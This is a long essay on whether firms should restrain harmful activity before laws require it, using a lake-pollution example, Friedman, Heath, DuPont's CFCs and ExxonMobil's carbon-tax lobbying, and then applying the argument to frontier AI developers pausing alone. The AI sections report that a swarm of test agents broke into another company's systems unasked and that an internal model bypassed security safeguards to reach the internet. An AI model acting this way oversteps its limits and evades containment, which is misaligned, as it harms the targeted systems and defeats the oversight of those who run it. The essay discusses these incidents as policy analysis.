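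Godoy gives an example where early compliance seems important even though it has no direct effect. A hundred very rich people fly enormous jets for fun, and together they emit as much carbon as our whole world has emitted. If one of them stops, the other ninety-nine will use the empty airspace to fly more, and the total will stay the same. Godoy thinks each flyer should stop anyway. If one of them campaigned for a ban on the hobby but never missed a flight, the other ninety-nine would probably ignore her, and legislators might too. The group is so small that everyone would notice if she stopped, which gives her a reason to stop that a single driver among millions lacks.

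These requirements aren't equally strict. A firm that pays others to block the rule isn't seeking it, however specific its own proposal is. Cost and early compliance are matters of degree, and a firm that can't safely comply early can partly make up for this by spending more on the campaign.

### Penalising the scrupulous

The main objection to early compliance is that it puts the agents who care most at a disadvantage. A firm that fits a filter when its rivals don't falls behind them, and if it goes out of business, the campaign loses a supporter. The law may then add to the disadvantage if it favours those who polluted most in the past. Suppose a law tells every firm to halve its discharge from the previous year's level. Rivals that still discharge 100 tonnes may continue with 50, while a firm that has already cut back to 40 must cut to 20.

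Expecting only people who call for rules to follow them before they become law may also discourage advocacy, since the easiest way to avoid a charge of hypocrisy is to say nothing. Critics can encourage this unintentionally, because a campaigner with a large house makes a better story than a neighbour with a similar house who doesn't campaign. But the neighbour's emissions do as much harm, and he also has a duty to seek rules. He deserves more criticism than the campaigner because he neglects both that duty and the duty to limit his emissions.

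An advocate can avoid part of the penalty by proposing limits based on what firms discharged five years ago, so that no firm loses by having cut back since then. It can also make its restraint conditional. If a firm at the lake binds itself to fit a filter as soon as two others have done so, it will end no lower than the 0 it started from, and the other firms will have a commitment to respond to. It still gives up the 2 million it could gain by free riding on their filters, but it has no good claim to that money.

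A firm can measure its waste, publish the figures and design a filter without a promise from anyone else. This costs far less than running a filter alone, and it gives officials evidence that a rule requiring filters is practical. If running a filter alone would bankrupt the firm, it has a strong objection to any demand that it do so. It should open its accounts to support that claim, because its rivals could claim the same whether or not it was true.

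## What firms owe beyond obeying the law

Firms seem to have better reasons than citizens for waiting until a law binds everyone. A firm that fits a filter raises its own costs, so competitors without filters can charge less and take its customers. A driver who gives up a Sunday outing loses an afternoon's pleasure, but no rival gains from it. The firm's managers are also spending money that belongs to investors, who may care less about the lake than the managers do.

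Other differences point the opposite way. One company can cause a large part of a danger. In 1988 DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, so it could hardly call its contribution negligible. Large firms also have far more influence over the law than a voter does, because they can meet ministers, supply the technical data that officials rely on, and pay for campaigns.

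### Profit within the rules of the game

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) gave the best-known argument for leaving social problems to government. He argued that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interests require is therefore spending other people's money, which may come from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices or from workers through lower wages. In effect, the executive is taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which in a democracy is the job of elected governments. Friedman added that running a company does not teach anyone how much of the burden of a social problem the company ought to bear.

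Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to leave to slow political processes. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. He did not object to sole proprietors spending their own money on cleaner water.

This is a version of the deferral argument that requires less of firms than step 5 does, because they must obey binding rules but need not seek them. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, points out that Friedman gave more space to the argument about democracy, though people now mostly remember the claim that managers are the owners' agents.

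The claim about agents can't justify much by itself, because owners can't authorise a manager to do what they may not do themselves. If it would be wrong for the owner of a small workshop to make the town ill, it is also wrong for a manager hired by a thousand shareholders. The argument about democracy works well against an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation, which was one of Friedman's examples. It works less well for pollution, because the townspeople fall ill and pay for water treatment when a firm discharges waste, and they have no vote on the firm's decisions either. If spending shareholders' money without their consent is a kind of tax, so is leaving the town with the illness and the water treatment bill.

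### When the players write the rules

Friedman argued that a business should increase its profits "so long as it stays within the rules of the game". He assumes that somebody else writes the rules, and he doesn't discuss in the essay how much a company may spend on changing them.

Suppose again that each 3 million filter at the lake is worth only 0.5 million a year to each firm, and 2.5 million a year to the town downstream. A law that requires all five filters would then cost each firm a net 0.5 million a year and bring the town 12.5 million. Managers who consider only their owners' profits have reason to spend up to 0.5 million a year each to stop the law. If 50,000 people live in the town, each gains 250 a year on average, which is too little for most of them to hire a lobbyist or sit through hearings. The firms may well defeat a law that most citizens want while obeying every law in force.

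Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms they govern. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Firms can do this by keeping rules weak or by making them strict in ways that hurt competitors. If a new rule requires a monitoring station that costs 1 million a year to run, a company with sales of 500 million can easily afford it, but a company with sales of 5 million may have to close. A large firm that calls for tough regulation may therefore be seeking protection from smaller rivals.

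Friedman would probably have objected to this, since he also required "open and free competition without deception or fraud". But a limit on how firms may influence the law can't come from the law alone, because a firm with enough influence can change that limit too. Friedman therefore needs a moral limit on lobbying, which means that firms owe more than obedience to the law. His argument is weaker for a company that helped to write the rules than for a small company that doesn't try to influence them.

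### Heath's rules for healthy competition

The philosopher Joseph Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, agrees with Friedman that managers work for the owners. He disagrees about how they may earn a profit, and his argument starts from the reason for letting firms compete. Sellers would earn more if they all kept their prices high, but each is tempted to cut its price and take sales from the others. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and antitrust law keeps sellers in it because competition benefits buyers and everyone else can learn from the resulting prices how scarce things are.

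Competition is therefore good only when it benefits people who aren't competing, and some forms of it don't. Heath contrasts athletic training with steroid use. When one athlete trains harder, the others have to as well, but spectators see better performances and the athletes usually end up healthier. Steroids put the same pressure on rivals but damage the athletes' health. Firms can get into a similar race. In Hungary in 1994, paprika makers added ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. So many did it that officials had to take all the country's paprika off the shelves.

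The law can't anticipate every such trick, so Heath thinks firms must not exploit market failures, even legally. In a market failure, seeking profit doesn't serve the public, for instance because buyers can't tell what they are getting or because the trade harms bystanders. He also thinks firms must not cheat when nobody is checking, use loopholes, or copy rivals who do. They also must not oppose rule changes meant to correct a market failure. Heath calls lobbying against such changes "doubly unethical", because the firm exploits the failure and then spends money to preserve it. His examples include the oil industry's fight against the ban on leaded petrol and American carmakers' lobbying against mandatory seat belts.

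If Heath is right, step 4 of the deferral argument is false for a firm whose waste harms the town. Such a firm should stop the harm whether or not a law requires it to, and it certainly should not fight such a law. Bennett adds a practical reason for this view. If managers treat fines as just another cost, the state has to spend far more on monitoring and enforcement than if they restrain themselves.

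Heath's last rule leaves two gaps. It forbids firms to oppose a good law but doesn't require them to support one, so a firm can stay silent without breaking the rule. A firm can also oppose a good bill while claiming that it supports the aim and objects only to the details.

It can also be hard to tell which conduct makes a market work better. Bennett gives the example of oil. Producers have long used cartels to push prices above the competitive level, which is a market failure. But burning oil damages the climate, and because users don't pay for that damage, a competitive price would be too low. If the producers had stopped fixing prices for ethical reasons, people would have burned more oil, probably with a worse result. Heath replies, in a passage Bennett quotes, that such cases are unusual and that pollution and price fixing are almost always bad. That is a good answer for a manager wondering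 whether to discharge waste into a lake, but it is less useful to an executive who has to choose between two imperfect climate policies.

### A firm that restraint would bankrupt

Surgeons don't suffer for refusing to perform unnecessary operations when another surgeon does, but competitors in a market would suffer for refusing to copy a rival's misconduct. Heath concludes that this pressure may *excuse* a firm that breaks his rules, meaning we may blame it less, but doesn't make breaking them *permissible*. *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification? (1991)* proposes conditions under which other people's conduct can justify joining in. One condition concerns unavoidable harm to the person who refuses, which can include going out of business.

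Heath doesn't say exactly when the excuse applies, so we can test it on two firms at the lake. The filters have the same cost and effect as in the last example. The figures are annual profits in millions.

| | Profit now | Fits a filter alone | All five fit filters by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Firm B | 0.3 | −2.2 | −0.2 |

Either firm would lose money if it alone fitted a filter, so each can truthfully say that doing so would ruin it. But firm A could survive if its rivals had to fit filters too, so it is in danger only because they refuse. If it closed, they would probably take over its customers and discharge about as much waste. Heath's excuse fits this kind of case best.

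Firm B would lose money even if all its rivals complied. It stays in business only because the town bears part of its costs, and by Heath's own standard a healthy market would let it close. In practice, a law that raised every firm's costs would probably raise prices too, which might save firm B. If it didn't, the workers would have a good claim to government help, but the firm still wouldn't have a right to stay open by making the townspeople bear part of its costs.

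How bad the harm is also matters. A paprika maker who could not stay in business without lead paint should go out of business.

The excuse doesn't cover lobbying against the law, even for firm A. Firm A's excuse for polluting is that its rivals would otherwise destroy it, and the law would remove that threat. The law would also halve its profit, so its owners would have a financial reason to fight it. But if firm A lobbies against the law, it is choosing to keep the competitive pressure it uses to excuse its pollution.

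Heath presents his rules as an ideal and admits that competition would probably prevent any company from following all of them soon. This makes his view less useful to a manager deciding how much to spend on filters this year. His advice about lobbying is still clear, because staying out of a campaign against a law has no direct cost and could help rivals only if the law passes, in which case it binds them too.

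### Firms that stand in for governments

Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo expect more of firms than Heath does. Their theory, political corporate social responsibility, starts from the observation that large companies already do some of the work of governments. In countries with weak states, they may run clinics, protect workers' rights or set environmental standards. In doing so, they exercise political power, which needs democratic approval. As Bennett summarises their view, companies should therefore work out their policies in open discussion with the people they affect and the wider public.

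Suppose the lake lies in a country whose environment ministry has collapsed. Heath would tell each firm to stop harming the town. Scherer and Palazzo would also have the firms meet with townspeople, fishers and campaigners to agree on limits for the whole lake. Such an agreement fills one of the gaps in Heath's view, since a firm that controlled only its own waste would leave the other four free to ruin the water.

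Hussain and Moriarty (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, object that this solution lets companies hold other people to account, when the aim was to hold companies to account. They want firms to be "functionaries", who answer to a democratic process, rather than "supervising authorities", who help to direct it. They argue that only political campaign groups and other organisations that really represent people's political views should make policy. Their proposal would change bodies such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives companies a say in its standards.

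Hussain and Moriarty argue that limiting companies' power in the discussion would not be enough. The main problem is that a company in a competitive market is under constant pressure to make profits, so it will tend to argue for profitable policies whether or not they serve the common good. The company also can't claim to speak for its staff, because people choose an employer mainly for the job, much as they join a basketball team to play basketball, and their political views play little part.

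This is a strong objection to giving the five firms votes on the lake's limits. It is weaker if nobody else can set them, and Hussain and Moriarty concede that campaign groups don't represent every legitimate interest. It also doesn't count against unilateral restraint, because a firm that fits its own filter isn't governing anyone. The same is true of a firm that pays for clean drinking water while the ministry is closed, as long as it doesn't provide the water in exchange for the town's silence.

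### DuPont and the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. But *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) recounts that the company also urged US officials to delay regulation for two or three years until the science was clearer. When regulators proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped found a trade association to resist them.

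In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products and a DuPont customer, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large companies followed before federal agencies acted. This is a rare example of one firm's restraint spreading quickly. But European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont learned that a rule binding only some producers could lose them business to the others.

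British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, DuPont's scientists found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported a treaty to limit emissions worldwide, arguing that only cooperation between countries would work. DuPont still saw no immediate danger in current emissions.

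DuPont also stood to profit. CFCs had become cheap bulk chemicals that earned little, while the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the expertise to make them. Nobody would pay those prices while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments restricting them. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty benefited big producers at the expense of small ones, especially in developing countries. DuPont also preferred a compromise treaty to the stricter American law it thought might otherwise pass.

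DuPont complained in a 1986 statement that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to develop substitutes. But it acknowledged in the same statement that in the late 1970s and early 1980s it had wanted further regulation to wait for more research.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still refused to stop making CFCs because he thought the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. An international panel then reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after Heckert's refusal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company called for a complete phase-out.

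DuPont's executives insisted that the scientific evidence alone had changed their minds. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and expected regulators to speed up the phase-out anyway. But profit doesn't fully explain the timing. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s and stopped funding the research when the threat of regulation faded. By 1986 the science was more alarming and strict rules were more likely. This history fits Maxwell and Briscoe's view that science, politics and commercial interest were all necessary.

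A manager who followed Friedman could have done almost everything that DuPont did, opposing limits when they threatened profits and supporting them when they promised a better market. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a teaching case, credits the 1988 decision with speeding up the industry's transformation and helping the ozone layer to heal. But for more than ten years before that, the profit motive had worked against regulation. Under Heath's rule, that earlier opposition would be wrong to the extent that DuPont was protecting its sales. Honest doubt would be harder to condemn, since reports from the US National Academy of Sciences in the early 1980s had lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent.

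Governments could reasonably accept DuPont's help despite its interest in the treaty. Its scientists understood the subject, and the industry's admission that substitutes could be ready in about five years greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. But DuPont also proposed that a committee including producers seek a consensus to guide American negotiators, a role that Hussain and Moriarty would deny to companies. Congress later protected the public interest better by acting independently of the industry. It taxed the windfall profits from scarcer CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes that DuPont had defended, because they also damaged ozone.

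### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

By 2021, ExxonMobil had publicly supported a carbon tax for years. That year, Greenpeace activists posing as recruiters secretly recorded Keith McCoy, one of its senior Washington lobbyists, saying that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans and that the company more or less knew this. "But it gives us a talking point," he added, according to HuffPost. He also described efforts to weaken the climate measures in President Biden's infrastructure plan (Michigan Public, 2021). In a letter to McCoy, the House Oversight Committee (2021) quoted him as admitting that the company had fought some of the science and joined "shadow groups" to oppose early climate efforts.

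McCoy's defence, in the Energy News Bulletin, was that none of this was illegal and that "we were looking out for our shareholders". This is close to Friedman's position, except that Friedman ruled out deception.

Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, apologised for the remarks. In a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2021), he said they in no way represented the company's position and reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to carbon pricing. S&P Global (2021) reported that the company was still calling for a carbon price that December.

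The recording doesn't prove that ExxonMobil's support was insincere. McCoy thought he was talking to a recruiter and may have exaggerated his cunning, and executives can sincerely want a tax that their lobbyists think has no chance of passing. But lobbying Congress was his job, so he was in a good position to know how the company used its support.

Whatever ExxonMobil intended, a firm can profit from endorsing a rule that would hurt it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a carbon tax would cost a company 1 billion a year, and that the company's endorsement raises the chance of the tax by one percentage point. The endorsement then adds 10 million a year to the company's expected costs. If it also lowers the chance of a fuel standard by ten percentage points, and that standard would cost the company 200 million a year, it saves an expected 20 million a year. The company gains 10 million a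 year on average by endorsing the tax.

DuPont's support for a treaty was easier to believe than ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax, because governments were about to negotiate the treaty and DuPont then had to operate under the result. In 2021 ExxonMobil was not in that position, since Congress had not passed a carbon tax. Outsiders could judge the company only by the previous section's tests for advocacy, above all by what it lobbied for and against when other climate bills could realistically pass.

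### What a firm can leave to government

A firm can leave government to decide how much waste the lake can take, how to divide that amount between firms, and how to punish those who exceed their share, because the firm has no authority over its rivals and too large a stake in the answer. It can also leave aside social problems that its business doesn't contribute to. Friedman was right that a chemical company has no special competence to fight inflation.

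A firm must reduce the serious harm its own business does, rather than leave it to government, if it can do so without being ruined or replaced by a worse firm. Investors are entitled only to profits that the firm may rightly earn, so their claims don't change this duty. Managers who worry about spending other people's money can let shareholders vote on whether to reduce the harm. Friedman objected even to that, because the shareholders who lose the vote also have to pay. But those shareholders can sell their shares, while most people living downstream of a firm's pollution can't easily move.

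A firm also shouldn't obstruct rules that would correct the harm, directly or through a trade association. If it is large enough to affect the outcome, it should speak in favor of such rules, because its duty to seek them grows with its influence.

A firm may also know things about a risk that nobody else does. A firm that discharges a new solvent can wait for the environment agency to set a permanent limit, but the agency can't set one for a chemical it doesn't know about. The firm should tell the agency what it is discharging, hand over its toxicity tests, including those with unfavorable results, and keep the discharge as low as it can afford to until the agency decides.

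## Whether an AI developer should slow down alone

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in much the same position as the firm with the new solvent. They know more about their product than any agency does, and no law yet sets how fast they may improve it. Some of their executives say openly that it could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described the main dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). People could lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and AI could seriously disrupt the economy.

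Two recent developments worried Amodei most. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. And during an internal test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a swarm of AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

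### The race argument

Developers who believe this usually blame competition for their speed. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made an early version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that spends longer making a system safe may reach the market after its rivals, so each has a reason to spend less on safety than they would all prefer.

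Askell and her co-authors think companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot when they all cooperate, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting others' cooperation, and suffer badly when nobody cooperates. In the first lake example, the last four factors correspond to the payoffs of +2, −2, +4 and 0, respectively.

Fear of catastrophe could turn the race into an assurance game. A developer that thought racing would probably kill everyone, including its own staff, would gain nothing by continuing after its rivals had stopped. But a developer that thinks the danger is small, or that it can manage it better than others, still has a motive to free ride by racing while others stop. Developers that disagree about the risk may therefore need different remedies, because rivals' promises to stop may persuade only those that fear catastrophe to stop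 too.

### Companies that could each do the damage alone

Premise 1 of the deferral argument, that only binding rules can reduce the risk adequately, is plausible here, because no developer can make its rivals careful. Premise 2, that one agent's restraint has no reasonable prospect of reducing the risk, is much less secure. Johnson's exception covers users who could damage the commons whatever others did. A frontier developer is more like such a user than like a herder with a few sheep, since the agents in Amodei's swarm example all belong to a single company.

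The difficulty is that there are several such factories. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 22.6 per cent. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, it falls to about 18.5 per cent. The remaining danger is great, but a reduction of four percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe is very large. A company in this position therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that stopping alone would make no difference, unless it has evidence that the others would take over the work it gave up.

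An AI developer also needs a stronger excuse than a bystander does, because it creates a risk for people who never agreed to it. A computer scientist who never campaigns against OpenAI only fails to prevent a risk, and a busy life may be excuse enough for that. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Few of us would let a chemical company run a plant with a risk anywhere near that high, however useful its products were.

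Suppose a bus has to go down a mountain road, and if a slightly drunk man doesn't drive it, a very drunk one will. The first man may be right to take the wheel. But he should drive slowly, let a sober passenger watch the road, and hand over the keys as soon as a sober driver gets on. He is excused only for what he has to do to keep the other man from driving.

AI development differs from the bus case because a developer that takes part does not keep the others out. When Anthropic trains a model, OpenAI and Google train theirs too. George, the chemist in Williams's example, could at least keep a zealous rival out of the only post by taking it. A developer that defends its work by arguing that a worse one would replace it therefore has to show that its presence makes the other developers safer, or that its absence would make them less safe.

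Amodei makes a claim of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "race to the top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's safety methods and compete with it to look responsible. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, the race to the top justifies staying near the frontier but not pushing it forward.

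### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and committed Anthropic to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. The pledge did not explicitly depend on what other companies did, so it looked like a promise of unilateral restraint.

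Anthropic's pledge was less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

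The policy did influence other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Announcing its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) also credits the first version with leading it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, alone and at what it calls reasonable cost. This is good evidence that safeguards a company can afford may spread without a law. It is much weaker evidence that other companies would copy a long pause, because none of them had to do so here.

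In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

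Anthropic gave other reasons in the announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. And one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, since researchers at the think tank RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers. This last reason doesn't support dropping the pledge by itself. Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't build the required safeguards, and only the race argument explains why it should go ahead instead.

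The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will still delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, but now starts from weaker ones that it tightens if others tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

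A policy that requires a company to delay only when it is well ahead of its rivals will not often require delay, because clear leads are rare. Anthropic said in the autumn of 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

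Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the revision, partly because an actual pause would have been a credible signal that could have moved others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable while going ahead anyway won't have the same effect. They later viewed the revision more favourably because they preferred honesty to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought it better to break the commitment openly than silently. They are right that candour is better than a quiet breach, but being candid about a weaker promise doesn't show that the company owes nothing stronger.

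### An offer to slow down if others do

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, proposed a way for developers around the world to check that their rivals had slowed down. They wrote that if such a system existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *The architecture of a pause*).

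The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange, but objected that it would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

This is the attitude of a player in an assurance game, and it is reasonable, but it is weaker than the conditional promise available to a firm at the lake, which can bind itself to fit a filter once two others have done so. Anthropic only stated an expectation, and made it depend on a verification system that nobody had built. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) objects that verification isn't the main obstacle, because the hard part is getting rivals, especially rival states, to commit. That is true of a rival that wants to win regardless of the consequences. But if developers would stop once they could trust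 one another, verification could be enough to get them to stop.

Developers could also agree to pause only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, instead of committing to a general pause in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which the developer of the failing model pauses the relevant work and other developers, once they learn of the failure, pause related work too. Developers resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. This gives the developer that reports the failure some assurance that it won't lose the lead simply by being honest.

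### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say

OpenAI took a different position the same week. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports OpenAI's view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately decide the rules, and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI innovation.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about who may set rules for everyone, and it matches premise 1. But it doesn't support step 4, that nobody owes unilateral restraint, because a developer can slow its own work without deciding anything for its rivals. Going at full speed while waiting for governments is also a choice of pace, and it exposes the public to the result, much as the lake firm does when it keeps discharging 100 tonnes a year while it waits for a limit.

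Google DeepMind's position is less detailed. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow development without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Trent reports that Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. But Constantin notes that on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its latest delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

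### Restraint without waiting for rivals

By then, two developers had already slowed down on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

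These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks without losing its place at the frontier, but not that it would stop before an accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that developers need predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's later measures went somewhat further:

| Measure | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | In September it committed itself to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and it has since begun working with them |
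| Releases | It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Staff | It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 others |
| Next model | It delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January |
| Self-improvement | It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable |

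Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, and that he would extend it if safety work fell short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So a company can adopt several forms of restraint and still improve its models faster than before.

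Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished a round of pre-training and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Evaluators with access to the company's schedule could find out.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence of what a delay costs, and the shares had just fallen below their initial price. Still, the rise doesn't support the idea that a delay of this length would ruin the company, which is the kind of excuse Hobbes and Heath would accept.

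### What stopping alone might achieve

Supporters of a longer unilateral stop think its main effect would be on other people. A company gives nothing up by issuing a warning, and the public can dismiss the warning as marketing if the company is still racing ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for everybody to slow down. If everyone slows equally, the leader stays in front. A leader that stopped alone would give up that advantage, so legislators would have more reason to believe it was sincere, and rivals would find it harder to tell their own staff that no company could stop.

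If Anthropic stopped, its rivals would also be under less pressure, with no new Claude model to match, and would have fewer results to learn from. Amodei has admitted that a leading company speeds up the field, which implies that the field would slow somewhat without it.

The strength of the signal would depend on how the company explained its decision. If it said only that its safety methods weren't adequate, people might suspect a technical failure or a shortage of money. It would be more convincing if it published specific evidence, let outside evaluators confirm it, and showed that the same problem affected its rivals' models. It could also say how long it would stop, what would make it resume, and what it wanted others to do meanwhile.

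The case against a long stop is that less careful rivals would take the lead while the company lost money, researchers and access to ministers. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, adds that delay would postpone the benefits of advanced AI and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

Probably the most important of these claims is that safety research would be lost, and Amodei partly undermines it. In September he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well. He thought an extra year or two of work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a company that stopped training more capable models could do useful safety research for some time with the ones it already had. It would still need money for computers and salaries, which its existing products might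 provide until customers left for better ones. A company that had fallen behind would find it harder to get rivals to use its results, but they could still adopt its methods if those were good and free.

### Running the replacement test

In the replacement test, stopping changes the risk by *f* × *k* − 1, where *f* is the share of the activity that others take up and *k* is how dangerous it is in their hands. For an AI developer, we should also add the danger from losing any safety work, and subtract the danger that rivals and governments remove in response. In the table, whose figures are all invented, one developer and four rivals each create one unit of danger.

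| What happens when the developer stops | *f* | *k* | Added by lost safety work | Removed by the response | Change in total danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally careful rivals fill half the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Equally careful rivals fill all of it | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Less careful rivals fill most of it | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| The same, but all four rivals also cut their own danger by a fifth | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
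| Reckless rivals fill all of it, despite the same response | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +1.7 |

The rivals' response matters a great deal because it applies to four companies, while the developer removes the danger from only one by slowing down. In the third row, rivals would have to cut their danger by just a tenth for the developer to break even. In the last row, where reckless companies fill the gap, the required cut is more than three-fifths.

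It is easy to overestimate *f*. If Anthropic stopped serving its customers, those customers could move to OpenAI or Google within days. But Amodei's worst fears are about what the most capable models can do, not how many customers each company has. Rivals a few months behind would probably reach the same capabilities a few months later whether or not they gained those customers. So if one developer stopped, it could briefly delay the danger and leave fewer companies able to cause it, though there might be no delay if that developer was behind the leaders.

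The developer also controls part of *f*. If it dismisses its researchers and sells its computers, rivals can use them to go faster. It can prevent this by keeping both for safety research.

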